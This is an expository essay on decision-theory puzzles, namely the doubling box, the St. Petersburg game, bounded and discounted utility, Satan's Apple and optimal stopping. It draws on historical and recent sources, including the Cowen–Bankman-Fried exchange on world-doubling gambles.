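Suppose the box holds dollars, years of life or lives saved, and this amount, rather than the owner's utility, doubles each round. Omega can make this offer to anyone, and how long a person should keep accepting depends on how fast their utility rises with the amount.

In the gambling version, someone who holds an amount x gets 2x with probability p and loses everything otherwise. If every unit is worth as much to her as the last, her utility function is linear, u(x) = x. The gamble's expected utility is then 2px, so she accepts it at any x as long as p is above a half.

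### Power functions

A simple way to give her diminishing returns is to raise x to a power a between 0 and 1. If a is ½, her utility is the square root of the amount, and she needs four times as much money to be twice as well off. She accepts the gamble if

p × (2x)<sup>a</sup> ≥ x<sup>a</sup>, and therefore a ≥ log<sub>2</sub>(1/p).

The amount x cancels out. She therefore either accepts every round or refuses the first one, and winning never makes her more cautious.

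At a 51% chance of winning, she accepts only if a is at least 0.971, which means nearly linear utility. At a 90% chance, 0.152 is enough. If the stars in Goetz's deck double her money and a skull leaves her with zero utility, she draws when 0.5 × 2<sup>a</sup> + 0.4 is at least 1, so a must be at least about 0.263. Someone whose a is one third needs eight times the money to be twice as well off, but each card raises her expected utility by 3%, so she keeps drawing until a skull kills her.

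Refusing a gamble to double an amount doesn't make anyone immune to doubling-box gambles. The square-root person turns down the 51% gamble because its expected utility is only 0.72 times the utility of what she has, but she would take a 51% chance of quadrupling her money, and take it again every time she won. For any power a, multiplying the amount by 2<sup>1/a</sup> doubles the utility. At a = 0.1, each prize has to be 1,024 times the last to do this. Omega would have to offer enormous prizes, but there is always a larger one that doubles the utility again.

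### Logarithmic functions

A logarithm eventually grows more slowly than any of these powers. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, suppose for now that a loser keeps some small amount w. The utility function u(x) = ln(x/w) is then zero at ruin, and doubling the amount always adds the same 0.69 units of utility. That is a large gain for someone who holds 2w, whose utility it doubles, but it adds only a tenth for someone who holds 1,024w. She accepts if

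p × ln(2x/w) ≥ ln(x/w), and therefore x ≤ w × 2<sup>p/(1−p)</sup>.

At a 51% chance of winning, she stops once she holds more than 2.06w, and at 90% she stops above 512w.

This limit is very sensitive to the odds. If the gamble is over years of life and a loser has one hour left, then w is one hour. At a 90% chance of doubling her remaining life, a person with logarithmic utility refuses if she has more than 512 hours left, or about three weeks. At 95% the limit is 524,288 hours, or about 60 years, and at 99% it is roughly 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> years. With 50 years left, she would refuse the 90% gamble, accept the 95% gamble once, and accept the 99% gamble up to 81 times if she kept winning. Her chance of winning all 81 is 44%.

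Unless she is certain to win, she eventually stops doubling. But Omega can keep her gambling by offering prizes that grow faster. Squaring x/w doubles its logarithm, so each prize in the series 10w, 100w, 10,000w, 100,000,000w and so on is worth twice as much to her as the last. A 51% chance of the next prize is therefore worth 1.02 times what she has, so she accepts every time.

### Functions with a ceiling

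Now take u(x) = 1 − w/x, where a loser again keeps w. This function reaches half its ceiling of 1 at 2w and nine tenths of it at 10w. Someone with these preferences accepts a chance p of doubling her holding if

x ≤ w × (2 − p) / (2(1 − p)).

With a 51% chance she stops doubling at 1.52w, and with a 90% chance at 5.5w. At 51% she behaves much like the logarithmic person, who stops at 2.06w. They differ when Omega improves the prize. By the limit on total risk, she refuses a chance p of any prize, however large, once her utility exceeds p. This happens when she holds more than w/(1 − p), which is 2.04w at a 51% chance and 10w at 90%.

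Another common form is u(x) = 1 − e<sup>−cx</sup>, where c determines how quickly utility approaches its ceiling of 1. Utility reaches 63% of the ceiling at x = 1/c. If losing leaves her with nothing, she accepts a chance p of doubling x when p(1 − y<sup>2</sup>) ≥ 1 − y, where y = e<sup>−cx</sup>. This simplifies to p(1 + y) ≥ 1, or x ≤ ln(p/(1 − p))/c. If 1/c is $1 million, she takes the 51% gamble only while she has less than about $40,000, and the 90% gamble only while she has less than about $2.2 million. Above about $713,000, no prize is large enough for her to risk everything on a 51% chance of winning it.

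| Utility function | A loser keeps | Accepts a 51% chance of 2x | Accepts a 90% chance of 2x | With faster-growing prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | Nothing | Always | Always | Exposed, and doubling x is enough |
| x<sup>a</sup>, with a from 0.971 to 1 | Nothing | Always | Always | Exposed |
| √x | Nothing | Never | Always | Exposed, by quadrupling x |
| ln(x/w) | w | Up to 2.06w | Up to 512w | Exposed, by squaring x/w |
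| 1 − w/x | w | Up to 1.52w | Up to 5.5w | Immune |
| 1 − e<sup>−cx</sup> | Nothing | Up to 0.04/c | Up to 2.2/c | Immune |

Diminishing returns alone therefore protect people only from boxes whose prizes grow slowly enough. A person with logarithmic utility is safe from a box that doubles her money, unless she is certain to win, but she is exposed to a box that squares it.

### The St. Petersburg game

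Mathematicians took more than two centuries to establish this, using a single gamble for money. In 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli sent the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort a problem about a man who rolls a die until it shows a six. He wins 1 coin if this takes one roll, and the prize doubles with each extra roll. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* recounts that Montmort thought the problem was easy because he only had to sum the series. He did not compute the sum, which is infinite.

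In 1728 the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin. Someone tosses it until it lands heads and pays 1 ducat if the first heads comes on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. The plan to open the doubling box on the first heads has the same prizes and chances, but in utilons instead of ducats, so the expected winnings in Cramer's game are also infinite. Yet Nicolaus thought any fairly reasonable man would gladly sell his place in the game for 20 ducats.

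His cousin Daniel Bernoulli, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, English translation 1954), argued that people should average the utility of their winnings instead of the ducats. A pauper with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing might sensibly sell his ticket to a rich man for 9,000, and the rich man might be sensible to buy it. Bernoulli assumed that a small gain adds utility in proportion to its size and in inverse proportion to what the person already owns, so dy = b dx/x, where x is wealth, y is its utility and b is a constant. Adding up these small gains makes utility a logarithmic function of wealth. On this measure, the game is worth exactly 2 ducats to a man who owns nothing, about 3 to a man with 10 ducats, 4 to a man with 100 and 6 to a man with 1,000.

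Bernoulli also worked out how much someone with a fortune A should stake on an even chance of gaining G. The most he should risk is AG/(A + G), which is always less than A. Bernoulli concluded that a man who risks everything he owns "acts like a simpleton, however great may be the possible gain". For an even chance of doubling his fortune, G equals A and he should risk at most half. This matches the formula above, under which a logarithmic person at p = ½ stops once she holds more than 2w.

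But Bernoulli meant more than money by "everything." He counted a person's ability to earn a living as part of his fortune, and said that nobody owns nothing unless he starves to death. A beggar who would want 100 ducats to give up begging forever therefore has a fortune of 100 ducats, even with no coins. If he has coins and gambles them all away, he still has w = 100, so Bernoulli's measure lets him stake all his money if the odds and the prize are good enough. If he can stake it on a 51% chance of doubling his total fortune, he accepts until that fortune exceeds 206 ducats.

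Cramer had reached a similar solution ten years earlier, and Bernoulli printed his letter at the end of the paper. Cramer proposed two utility functions. In the first, money is worth its face value up to 2<sup>24</sup> ducats, about 16.8 million, and any further money is worth nothing, which makes the game worth 13 ducats. He admitted that this was not quite right, since 100 million gives more satisfaction than 10 million, though not ten times as much. His second function therefore used the square root of the amount, which makes the game worth about 2.9 ducats.

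Both of Cramer's functions and Bernoulli's logarithm give the original game a finite value, but only Cramer's capped function is bounded. The mathematician Karl Menger showed why this bound matters in an essay he had largely completed by 1923, published in German in 1934 and reissued in English as *The role of uncertainty in economics* (1979).

Menger kept the coin tosses but changed the prizes, so that getting the first heads on toss n raises a player's fortune from W to W × exp(2<sup>n</sup>). A win on the third toss multiplies the fortune by nearly 3,000, and a win on the fifth by about 79 trillion. A win on toss n has a 1/2<sup>n</sup> chance and raises the logarithm of the fortune by 2<sup>n</sup>, so each possible toss adds 1 to the player's expected gain in utility, and the total is again infinite.

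The same construction works for any utility function without a ceiling, because for every n some prize x<sub>n</sub> has a utility of at least 2<sup>n</sup>. HET Website's *Bernoulli and the St. Petersburg Paradox* describes how to build the game from such prizes. Omega can also put Menger's prizes in a box, so that they double the owner's utility each round. If utility has a ceiling B, the construction fails because no gamble can be worth more than B.

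Cramer's capped player is immune to endless doubling because ducats beyond 2<sup>24</sup> are worth nothing to him, but he values every ducat up to that cap equally. Starting from one ducat, he would accept 24 doublings in a row with a 51% chance of winning each, even though his chance of winning them all is about one in ten million.

Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, argues that Menger was wrong to insist on a ceiling on utility. Menger had said that no normal person would risk his whole fortune on the modified game, but a player who paid that much for a ticket couldn't lose, because even heads on the first toss pays about 6.4 times his fortune. Peters also points out that a logarithm gives total ruin a utility of minus infinity, so the infinite gain is no longer enough to justify buying a ticket if its price could leave the player with nothing.

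This objection depends on the ticket price. At any price below about 7.4 times the player's fortune, he can't end up with nothing, and his expected gain in utility is still infinite. The objection also doesn't apply to someone with logarithmic utility who faces a box and would keep w after a loss. Her utility at ruin is finite, and Menger's prizes still double her utility every round. She is safe only if losing would leave her with nothing, because then no prize could justify any risk of loss.

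Peters would defend the logarithm on other grounds. He judges a gamble by the average growth of one person's wealth over time, and rejects averaging over possible outcomes. When gains and losses multiply wealth, this growth rate has the same formula as expected logarithmic utility. Someone who follows Peters's rule refuses any gamble with a chance of total ruin, but she can still accept a gamble with Menger's prizes if a loss leaves her with something.

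Seidl (2012), in *The Petersburg Paradox*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from Menger. He sees the proposed solutions as disguised attempts to explain through people's behaviour why utility functions should have a ceiling.

The Stanford entry claims that the axioms of expected utility theory already guarantee a ceiling on utility, because an outcome of infinite utility would violate continuity: even the smallest chance of it would beat any ordinary prize. That shows only that each outcome has finite utility, and a linear function gives every amount of money a finite utility without having a ceiling. Deriving a ceiling requires applying continuity to Menger's gamble itself. Under a utility function without a ceiling, any chance of playing that gamble, however small, would beat any certain prize, so continuity would fail. An agent that has to satisfy the axioms only for gambles with finitely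 many outcomes can still value money linearly.

### The world-doubling button

Money has diminishing returns for someone who spends it on herself, because her second million buys things she wants less than what she bought with the first. The case for diminishing returns is weaker for years. According to the encyclopedia entry, which suggests days in Heaven as a prize, there is no clear reason why each day should add less value than the one before. The case is weaker still for lives, because the thousandth person a rescuer saves has as much to lose as the first.

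An interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast raised this contrast with Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The interviewer suggested that philanthropists are risk-neutral because their returns don't diminish as they do for people who spend on themselves, and that philanthropists might therefore come to predominate among the very rich. Bankman-Fried thought this was probably partly true, and added that people trying to help the world would be overrepresented among the most successful and "maybe least successful".

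Discussions of effective altruism credit the philosopher Thomas Hurka with a gamble in which pressing a button has a 51% chance of creating a new world and doubling all the utility in existence, and a 49% chance of destroying everything. If utility here means the total wellbeing in all lives, and a person's own utility function is linear in that total, each press multiplies her expected utility by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. She therefore has to accept a 49% risk of ending the world for an expected gain of only 2%. After ten presses, the chance that anything survives is about 1 in 840. After a hundred, it is less than 1 in 10<sup>29</sup>, and her expected utility is only 7.2 times what she started with.

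The economist Tyler Cowen put a similar gamble to Bankman-Fried in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022). Bankman-Fried had just said he felt very strongly that a Benthamite, someone who wants the greatest total happiness, should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen asked whether Bankman-Fried would play a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of losing it all, and whether he would keep playing.

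Bankman-Fried's main caveat was that the two Earths must not share a universe. If they did, people from the first might eventually have settled the second anyway, and the copy wouldn't double the value. Cowen told him to hold all that constant and asked, "Don't I just St. Petersburg paradox you into nonexistence?" Bankman-Fried answered that this might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

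He was right that this could happen over any fixed number of rounds. One player in 840 would win ten rounds and have 1,024 Earths. But Cowen had asked about someone who keeps playing, and that person loses everything with probability one, just as the endless card player dies. A player has to stop at some point to reach an enormously valuable existence, and if he values Earths linearly, he has no reason to stop at one round rather than the next.

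Later in the conversation, Bankman-Fried said that the mathematics works well as long as all the numbers are finite, and that his framework became unclear at infinite utility. But every prize in Cowen's game is a finite number of Earths. The difficulty arises whenever there is no limit on how much the next prize can be worth.

Cowen (2024) reprinted the exchange in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* after Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried. Kaplan had described him as "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life on earth". The remark shows how an outsider saw Bankman-Fried's attitude, but not whether lives have diminishing returns.

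*Value and population size* (Hurka 1983) defends principles on which adding people has more value when the population is small than when it is large. Even a slight tendency in this direction is enough to make someone refuse the button. If her utility for N Earths is N<sup>0.97</sup>, a 51% chance of two Earths is worth 0.999 times the one she has. But she would press a button with a 51% chance of three Earths, which is worth about 1.48 times what she has, and she would press it again after every win.

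An agent is immune to doubling-box gambles only if her utility has an upper limit. Suppose she values N Earths at N/(N + 1). The limit is then 1, and one Earth gives her half of it. She would refuse to stake that Earth on a 51% chance of 49 Earths or fewer, be indifferent at 50, and accept at 51 or more. If she won, she would never again risk everything at those odds.

Population ethicists disagree about whether to accept diminishing returns on people. One attraction is that they can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, that a big enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one of excellent lives. But Spears and Stefánsson (2021) argue in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics* that, on plausible assumptions about how many people ever live, such views have implications that should seem just as repugnant to anyone who objects to that conclusion. Adding up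 the value in each life also has problems. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson explains in the journal *Ergo* that combining that rule with expected value leaves some gambles with no defined value, so they can't be ranked against anything else.

### A ceiling without a floor

A ceiling on utility limits how good a prize can be, but not how bad a loss can be. The function 1 − w/x never exceeds 1, but it falls without limit as x shrinks towards zero. It is −1 when x is half of w, −3 at a quarter and −7 at an eighth. The function 1 − e<sup>−cx</sup> never falls below zero if x counts years or lives, because these can't be negative. If x is money and a person can go into debt, this function has no floor either. If 1/c is $1 million, each further $693,000 of debt makes the utility about twice as negative.

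Someone with such a function is still immune to doubling boxes, but threats can move her in much the same way. Suppose that a woman's utility function is 1 − w/x and that she has $100,000, which is her w. She faces a chance of 1/2<sup>n</sup> of losing all but w/2<sup>n</sup>. Her utility would then fall from 0 to −(2<sup>n</sup> − 1), so the threat has an expected cost of

(1/2<sup>n</sup>) × (2<sup>n</sup> − 1) = 1 − 1/2<sup>n</sup>.

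As n grows, the danger becomes less likely, but the expected loss of utility rises towards 1, the same loss as if she were certain to lose half her money. At n = 20, she would pay nearly $50,000 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of being left with ten cents. If the danger is instead being left with w/4<sup>n</sup>, she would pay all but about ten cents to avoid it.

The world-doubling button also has a counterpart for harms. Suppose a woman is suffering some harm, and a button has a 49% chance of ending it and a 51% chance of doubling it. Pressing multiplies the expected harm by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so she refuses. If she planned to press up to ten times, stopping as soon as the harm ended, she would have a 99.9% chance of relief. But she would also have a 1-in-840 chance of a harm 1,024 times as bad, which makes the plan's expected harm 22% greater than what she already suffers. The expected-value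 reasoning that requires her to decline almost certain relief also requires the person at Hurka's button to accept almost certain destruction.

A floor on how bad harm can be changes her answer, and she should press. If no harm can be more than 1,000 times as bad as hers, a plan of up to twenty presses has about a 1.4 in a million chance of failing, and its expected harm is only 0.14% of what she suffers now.

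If a person's utility has a ceiling but no floor, Omega can also reverse the St. Petersburg game, so that a first heads on toss n brings a harm of 2<sup>n</sup> utilons. The expected utility is minus infinity, so she would accept any certain harm, however great, to avoid playing. The ceiling does at least ensure that every gamble has an expected utility for her, even if it is minus infinity.

Someone whose utility has neither a ceiling nor a floor may be unable to assign some gambles an expected utility. In the Pasadena game, which the Stanford entry describes, a player tosses a coin until it first lands heads, on toss n. She wins 2<sup>n</sup>/n utilons if n is odd and loses 2<sup>n</sup>/n if it is even. The possible outcomes contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on to the expected utility. These terms add up to about 0.69 in that order, but reordering them can halve the sum or produce any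 other total. If her utility had a ceiling, the gains could contribute only a finite amount, and the order wouldn't matter.

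## Boxes that approach a limit, and boxes that outrun discounting

A ceiling on utility rules out endless doubling, but it doesn't guarantee a best day to open a box. In *The Doubling Box*, Mestroyer asked about an owner whose utility can't exceed 10 and whose box holds 5 utilons on the first day, 7.5 on the second and 8.75 on the third. The amount always rises the next day by half of the remaining gap to 10, but an owner who never opens the box gets nothing.

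On day n this box holds 10 − 10/2<sup>n</sup> utilons, which is always less than it will hold the next day, so again no day is best. Mestroyer hoped that nobody would read the doubling box as an argument against utility functions without a ceiling, and warned readers about "amputating the wrong limb". The warning is fair as far as the best day is concerned, because there can be no best day even when the utility function has a ceiling.

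But a ceiling greatly reduces what the owner gives up by stopping. Opening the limited box on day n forfeits at most 10/2<sup>n</sup> utilons, which is less than a hundredth of a utilon by day 10. In the doubling box, one more day always adds as much as the box already holds. An owner who opens it on day 10 gets 512 utilons, but she would have had another 512 a day later and over half a million more by day 20.

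Even a small risk of losing the limited box means there is a best day to open it. If the box has a 1% chance of vanishing each night, the owner should open it on day 6, when it holds 9.84 utilons, because a 99% chance of the next day's 9.92 is worth only 9.82. If the nightly risk is 0.1%, she should open it on day 9. With the doubling box and the same 1% risk, waiting another day is always worth 1.98 times what the box holds. She gains by waiting as long as the nightly risk is below half.

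### Discounting

Discounting means giving a later prize less weight than the same prize now. In the simplest version, each day of delay multiplies the weight by a fixed factor β. An owner looking ahead from day 1 then values opening the doubling box on day n at

β<sup>n−1</sup> × 2<sup>n−1</sup> = (2β)<sup>n−1</sup>.

If β is below a half, this shrinks with every day of waiting, so she should open the box immediately. At exactly a half, every day is equally good. Above a half, the value grows without limit and there is no best day. Discounting therefore outweighs daily doubling only for someone who cares less than half as much about tomorrow as about today, which means giving a prize a year away a weight of less than one in 10<sup>109</sup>. A discount rate of 5% a year only lowers the daily growth factor from 2 to 1.9997.

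Discounting can more easily offset growth that is slower than doubling. One of Mestroyer's commenters described an immortal government deciding when to tax companies that reliably earn 5% a year and reinvest it. The government can't use the money until it collects the tax, and its discount rate is lower than the companies' return. At a discount rate of 3%, money left untaxed for a century is worth nearly seven times as much to the government as money taxed today, so the government always has a reason to wait. This assumes that utility is linear in money. If the government's utility is the square root of the amount it collects, utility grows by only about 2.5% a year, so at the same discount rate the government does better by taxing now.

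Discounting also eventually makes it worth opening a box that grows by steady addition. *Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter of the statistician Thomas Ferguson's text on optimal stopping, covers a player who accumulates returns until she stops and takes the total. If the returns are always positive and independent, with the same distribution each round, she should stop once the total reaches the average return times β/(1 − β), where β is the discount factor per round. If a box gains one utilon a day and β is 0.99, its owner should open it when it holds 99. The same formula applies to a burglar deciding when to retire, with β as his chance of not getting caught on the next job. A 1% nightly risk of losing the box therefore has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.99.

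But as Mestroyer pointed out, a box can grow fast enough to make up for any discounting that never reaches zero. Let d(n) be the weight the owner gives to prizes on day n. If the box holds 2<sup>n−1</sup>/d(n) utilons on that day, its discounted value is 2<sup>n−1</sup>, as in the original puzzle. For an owner with a β of 0.1, the contents have to grow twentyfold every day. If her weights fall faster than any fixed rate, the contents have to grow at an increasing rate too, but a large enough prize always exists as long as her undiscounted utility has no upper bound.

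All of this assumes that the utilons in the box measure the prize's worth on the day she opens it. If Omega instead promises that the prize's utility, as she judges it on day 1, will double, that utility already includes her discounting, and applying it again would count it twice.

Since Mestroyer had answered ceilings and discounting separately, commenters suggested combining them. A forum user called Kindly proposed a function whose ceiling halves with each day of delay. Something that happens today can be worth up to 1,000 utilons, something tomorrow up to 500, and something in two days up to 250.

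| Days until opening | Utilons in the doubling box | Ceiling for that day | Worth to the owner today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 125 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 62.5 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.25 | 31.25 |
| 6 | 64 | 15.625 | 15.625 |
| 7 | 128 | 7.8125 | 7.8125 |

The best plan is to open the box in five days, for 31.25 utilons. A box that grew faster wouldn't help Omega much, because from the tenth day on, the ceiling is below the single utilon the owner could take immediately. She therefore never has more than ten days to compare, whatever the box contains.

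Kindly added that the owner has to be able to commit to the plan. Suppose that she can't, and that her ceilings start afresh each morning, with 1,000 for whatever happens that day. On the fifth day, the box holds 32 utilons, and she thinks that waiting two more days would bring her 128. Her best stopping time keeps moving later, so she postpones until the ninth day, when she opens the box for 512 because waiting until the tenth could bring at most 500. By her original preferences, anything that happens on the ninth day is worth less than 2 utilons.

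### Infinitely many steps in a finite time

Mestroyer conceded that Kindly's function defeated the original box and added a new box to the post. The time between the new box's steps keeps shrinking, so infinitely many steps fit into an interval too short for discounting to matter much, and the owner no longer has to wait for days.

Suppose someone with Kindly's preferences has a box that will disappear in 24 hours. After 12 hours it is worth 250 utilons to her, after 18 hours 375, after 21 hours 437.5, and so on towards 500. Each step halves both the time left and the gap to 500. There is no last moment before the box disappears, so whenever she opens it, she could have done better by opening it slightly later.

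A similar box works on someone who gives no weight to anything after some time T. One second before T, the box gains whatever amount is worth one utilon to her after discounting. It gains another utilon's worth half a second before T, another a quarter of a second before, and so on. Before T, the total passes every finite number, so her utility has no ceiling. She is exposed because the total reaches 1, 2, 4, 8 and every later power of two.

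Kindly's function has a ceiling, so the 24-hour box can't keep doubling for her, and Mestroyer has only taken away her best stopping time. Kindly wasn't worried by this and said that she only needed good reactions. After 16 steps, 1.3 seconds remain. Opening the box then forfeits less than 0.008 utilons, while even a 1-in-10,000 chance of missing the deadline would lower her expected utility by about 0.05, so she should already have opened it.

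Mestroyer replied that the owner was supposed to be able to think and open the box as fast as she liked, but had no way to trap someone who discounts by how much thinking she has done instead of by clock time. Kindly didn't claim to discount money that way, but saw a reason to stop deliberating. If you can name any sum and have settled on $100 quadrillion, which gives you 499 of a possible 500 utilons, then finishing the decision may be worth more to you than the last utilon.

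### The jump at infinity

In Mestroyer's limited box, the value of waiting approaches 10 as the wait gets longer, but waiting forever is worth 0. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call this kind of drop a discontinuity at infinity. In such cases, plausible principles seem to favour each choice in an infinite sequence, but the sequence converges to a choice with a much lower utility than the limit of the others' utilities.

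Pollock's EverBetter Wine has the same drop, however slowly it improves, because a bottle that nobody ever drinks is worth nothing.

With the limited box, Omega could remove the drop by giving 10 utilons to an owner who never opens it, which would make waiting forever the best plan. No finite prize would do the same for the doubling box, because on some day the box will be worth more than the prize, and the owner would do better to open it then.

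Bartha and colleagues concentrate on Satan's Apple, a puzzle from the same Arntzenius and colleagues paper as the Trump in Purgatory story. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take as many as she wants. If she takes infinitely many, she loses her place in the Garden of Eden, which matters more to her than any amount of apple. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns numbers to the story. The first piece is half of the apple, the second a quarter and so on. Each piece is worth its size, and expulsion has a value of −10. Taking the first n pieces is worth 1 − 1/2<sup>n</sup>, while taking all of them is worth 1 − 10 = −9.

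Satan tells Eve to consider the pieces one at a time. If she takes only finitely many of the others, the first piece gives her more apple without penalty. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will have to leave anyway and may as well have the extra piece. Either way, she is better off taking it. The same is true of every piece, so she takes them all.

Arntzenius and colleagues reply that this reasoning works only when the number of choices is finite. Suppose someone is choosing an outfit from a finite wardrobe, and her green pants go better than any other pair with whatever else she might wear. She should wear them, because some outfit is best and any outfit without them could be improved. But no combination of apple pieces is best. If Eve has to choose all her pieces at once, she can improve any finite selection by adding a piece, but it doesn't follow that she should take every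 piece. Similarly, on any given day the owner of a box would do better to open it the next day, but it doesn't follow that she should wait every day.

The case is harder if Satan offers the pieces one after another. If Eve can't commit herself in advance and is certain that her choice about one piece won't affect her later choices, Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is rationally required to take every piece, even though this gets her expelled. To make this easier to believe, they replace her with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37.

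The owner of a box has an advantage over Eve because opening the box ends the game, while refusing one piece of apple doesn't stop Eve from taking the rest. If the owner foresees that she will never open the box later, she should open it today, since anything is better than nothing. So although Eve can foresee disaster perfectly and still end up there, a rational owner who waits forever must keep wrongly expecting to open the box on some later day.

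Perfect foresight doesn't tell the owner when to stop, though. Suppose she knows on which days she would open the box if it were still closed. If there are infinitely many such days, on each of them she would do better to wait for the next. If there is a last such day, on the day after it she would know she was never going to open the box and should open it at once, so the earlier day wasn't the last. No pattern of opening days makes every decision rational, given correct expectations about the later ones. Mestroyer therefore advises the owner to predict her future self's behaviour as she would a physical object's, without assuming that her future self will decide well.

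Bartha and colleagues compare the preferences in these cases to those of a person who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which would make her a money pump. The owner of the limited box never prefers a shorter wait to a longer one, so her preferences don't form a cycle. Yet Omega could charge her half of what each extra day adds: 1.25 utilons for waiting until day 2, 0.625 for day 3, and so on. Each day is worth its price, but if she pays for all of them, she has spent 2.5 utilons on a box she never opens.

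This matters for the money-pump defence of the expected utility axioms, because the owner can lose in much the same way as someone who violates them, even though her preferences have no obvious defect. Bartha and colleagues examine several solutions, including binding oneself, and conclude that if none of them works, money-pump arguments are invalid.

### When a best stopping time exists

Mathematicians who study optimal stopping have two standard conditions that together guarantee a best stopping rule, which may be never to stop. *Optimal Stopping Under General Dependence Conditions* (1983) credits a theorem of this kind to a 1967 paper by Siegmund. Let Y<sub>n</sub> be what a player gets by stopping at round n, and Y<sub>∞</sub> what she gets by never stopping. The conditions are:

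1. E[sup Y<sub>n</sub>] is finite. Even someone who could look back over the whole game and choose the best moment to have stopped would expect only a finite amount.
2. lim sup Y<sub>n</sub> ≤ Y<sub>∞</sub>, with probability one. In the long run, the payoffs for stopping don't stay above, or keep returning to, some level higher than the payoff for never stopping.

The second condition rules out the jump at infinity.

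| Game | Expected payoff with hindsight | Long-run payoff for stopping | Payoff for never stopping | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling box | Infinite | Infinite | 0 | Both |
| Goetz's card game | Infinite | 0 | 0 | First |
| Box approaching 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | Second |
| Box approaching 500 in a day | 500 | 500 | 0 | Second |
| Satan's Apple | 1 | 1 | −9 | Second |
| Doubling box under Kindly's function | 31.25 | 0 | 0 | Neither |

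The card game violates only the first condition. A player who never stops will eventually draw a skull, after which stopping and continuing are both worth nothing, so there is no jump. But with hindsight she would have stopped just before the skull. Her chance of drawing at least k stars before a skull is (5/6)<sup>k</sup>, and k stars multiply her utility by 2<sup>k</sup>, so her expected payoff with hindsight is infinite.

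A ceiling on utility always guarantees the first condition, because no payoff can exceed it, but it doesn't guarantee the second. Discounting can guarantee both, but only if it makes the value of later prizes shrink towards zero. If the box doubles daily, an owner with a β of 0.4 satisfies both conditions, while one with a β of 0.6 satisfies neither. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a best day to exist. At a β of 0.5, opening the box is worth 1 on any day and never opening it is worth 0, so every day is a best day even though the second condition fails.

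*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, another chapter of Ferguson's text, explains why the obvious rule, which compares stopping now with stopping after exactly one more round, does so badly here. The rule is often good, and for some games with a deadline it is the best possible. But in two of Ferguson's examples without a deadline it is the worst possible, because a player who follows it continues forever and receives nothing.

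A deadline would solve the problem for both of Mestroyer's boxes. If the owner has to open the box by day 30, she should open it on day 30. As the deadline gets later, the value of her best plan approaches 10 for the limited box and grows without limit for the doubling box. But the limit of these plans is to wait forever, which is worth nothing.

### Choosing a day anyway

Someone given one of these boxes could avoid postponing forever by committing in advance to a day to open it, but she would still have to choose the day.

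The commitment may also have to be very firm. Arntzenius and colleagues credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with noticing that Eve isn't safe if she has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece despite her resolution. Over infinitely many pieces, she would, with probability one, slip infinitely often and lose the Garden. Such slips would help the owner of a box, because a one-in-ten-million chance each day of opening it by accident would make her certain to open it eventually.

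Arntzenius and colleagues also use binding to defend decision theory. They argue that Eve's ruin shows only that she lacks a useful ability, that of binding herself, and that neither she nor the theory is at fault. Meacham objects that an Eve who can bind herself has extra options and therefore faces a different decision. Even if she would be fine in that situation, the theory's advice is still bad in the one she is in.

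Meacham allows that we shouldn't blame a theory for a disaster that no theory could avoid without binding, but some theories do avoid this one. He describes a "cohesive" decision theory, on which an agent does at each point what she would have wanted at the outset to bind herself to do. It permits Eve to stop after a million pieces, with nothing forcing her to. Other philosophers have proposed theories that require her to stop where she had planned to.

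I don't expect an owner of the doubling box to get much further with Meacham's theory, because it selects the best overall plan and none of her plans is best. His objection succeeds against the claim that Eve's ruin doesn't count against standard decision theory. The lack of a best day is a separate problem that arises for anyone who ranks plans by their results.

Another proposal is to open the box at random, with the same chance each day. This has infinite expected utility if the daily chance is a half or less. Above a half, a daily chance of p has an expected utility of p/(2p − 1) utilons, which is 1.5 at 75% and 25.5 at 51%. One commenter suggested comparing the infinite values by how fast their sums grow, which favours smaller chances, but there is no smallest chance above zero. The commenter therefore proposed building a random number generator with as many bits as physically possible,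 running it every day, and opening the box when it produces the number zero. With 20 bits, the owner would have an even chance of still waiting after nearly 2,000 years.

If a player of Goetz's card game leaves with probability 2/7 before each draw, her chance of surviving the game is 80%. Her expected utility is nevertheless infinite, because the 5/7 chance of drawing again exactly offsets the 1.4 expected multiple. If she leaves with probability 1/10 instead, her chance of survival falls to 53% and her expected utility is still infinite. Expected utility doesn't distinguish between these plans, although most people would care about the difference in survival.

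An expected utility maximiser wouldn't follow through on a plan to open the box when a coin first lands heads, unless something made her obey the coin. The commenter thought the plan needed no commitment because every day looks the same, but that is why she would always put off opening the box. If her first heads comes on day 5, when the box holds 16 utilons, she can take the 16 or start the same plan again tomorrow, with infinite expected utility.

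Opening the limited box with probability p each day has a finite expected value of 10/(1 + p) utilons. At p = 1%, this is 9.90 utilons, less than the 9.92 from opening it on day 7.

Mestroyer's own answer is that the owner should wait as long as a finite mind can while still being sure to stop. This answer doesn't depend on whether her utility has a ceiling. One reader suggested that she stop when she can no longer comprehend the contents. Mestroyer disagreed, because the owner only needs to count the days. After a billion days, the number of days has ten digits, while the number of utilons has about 300 million digits.

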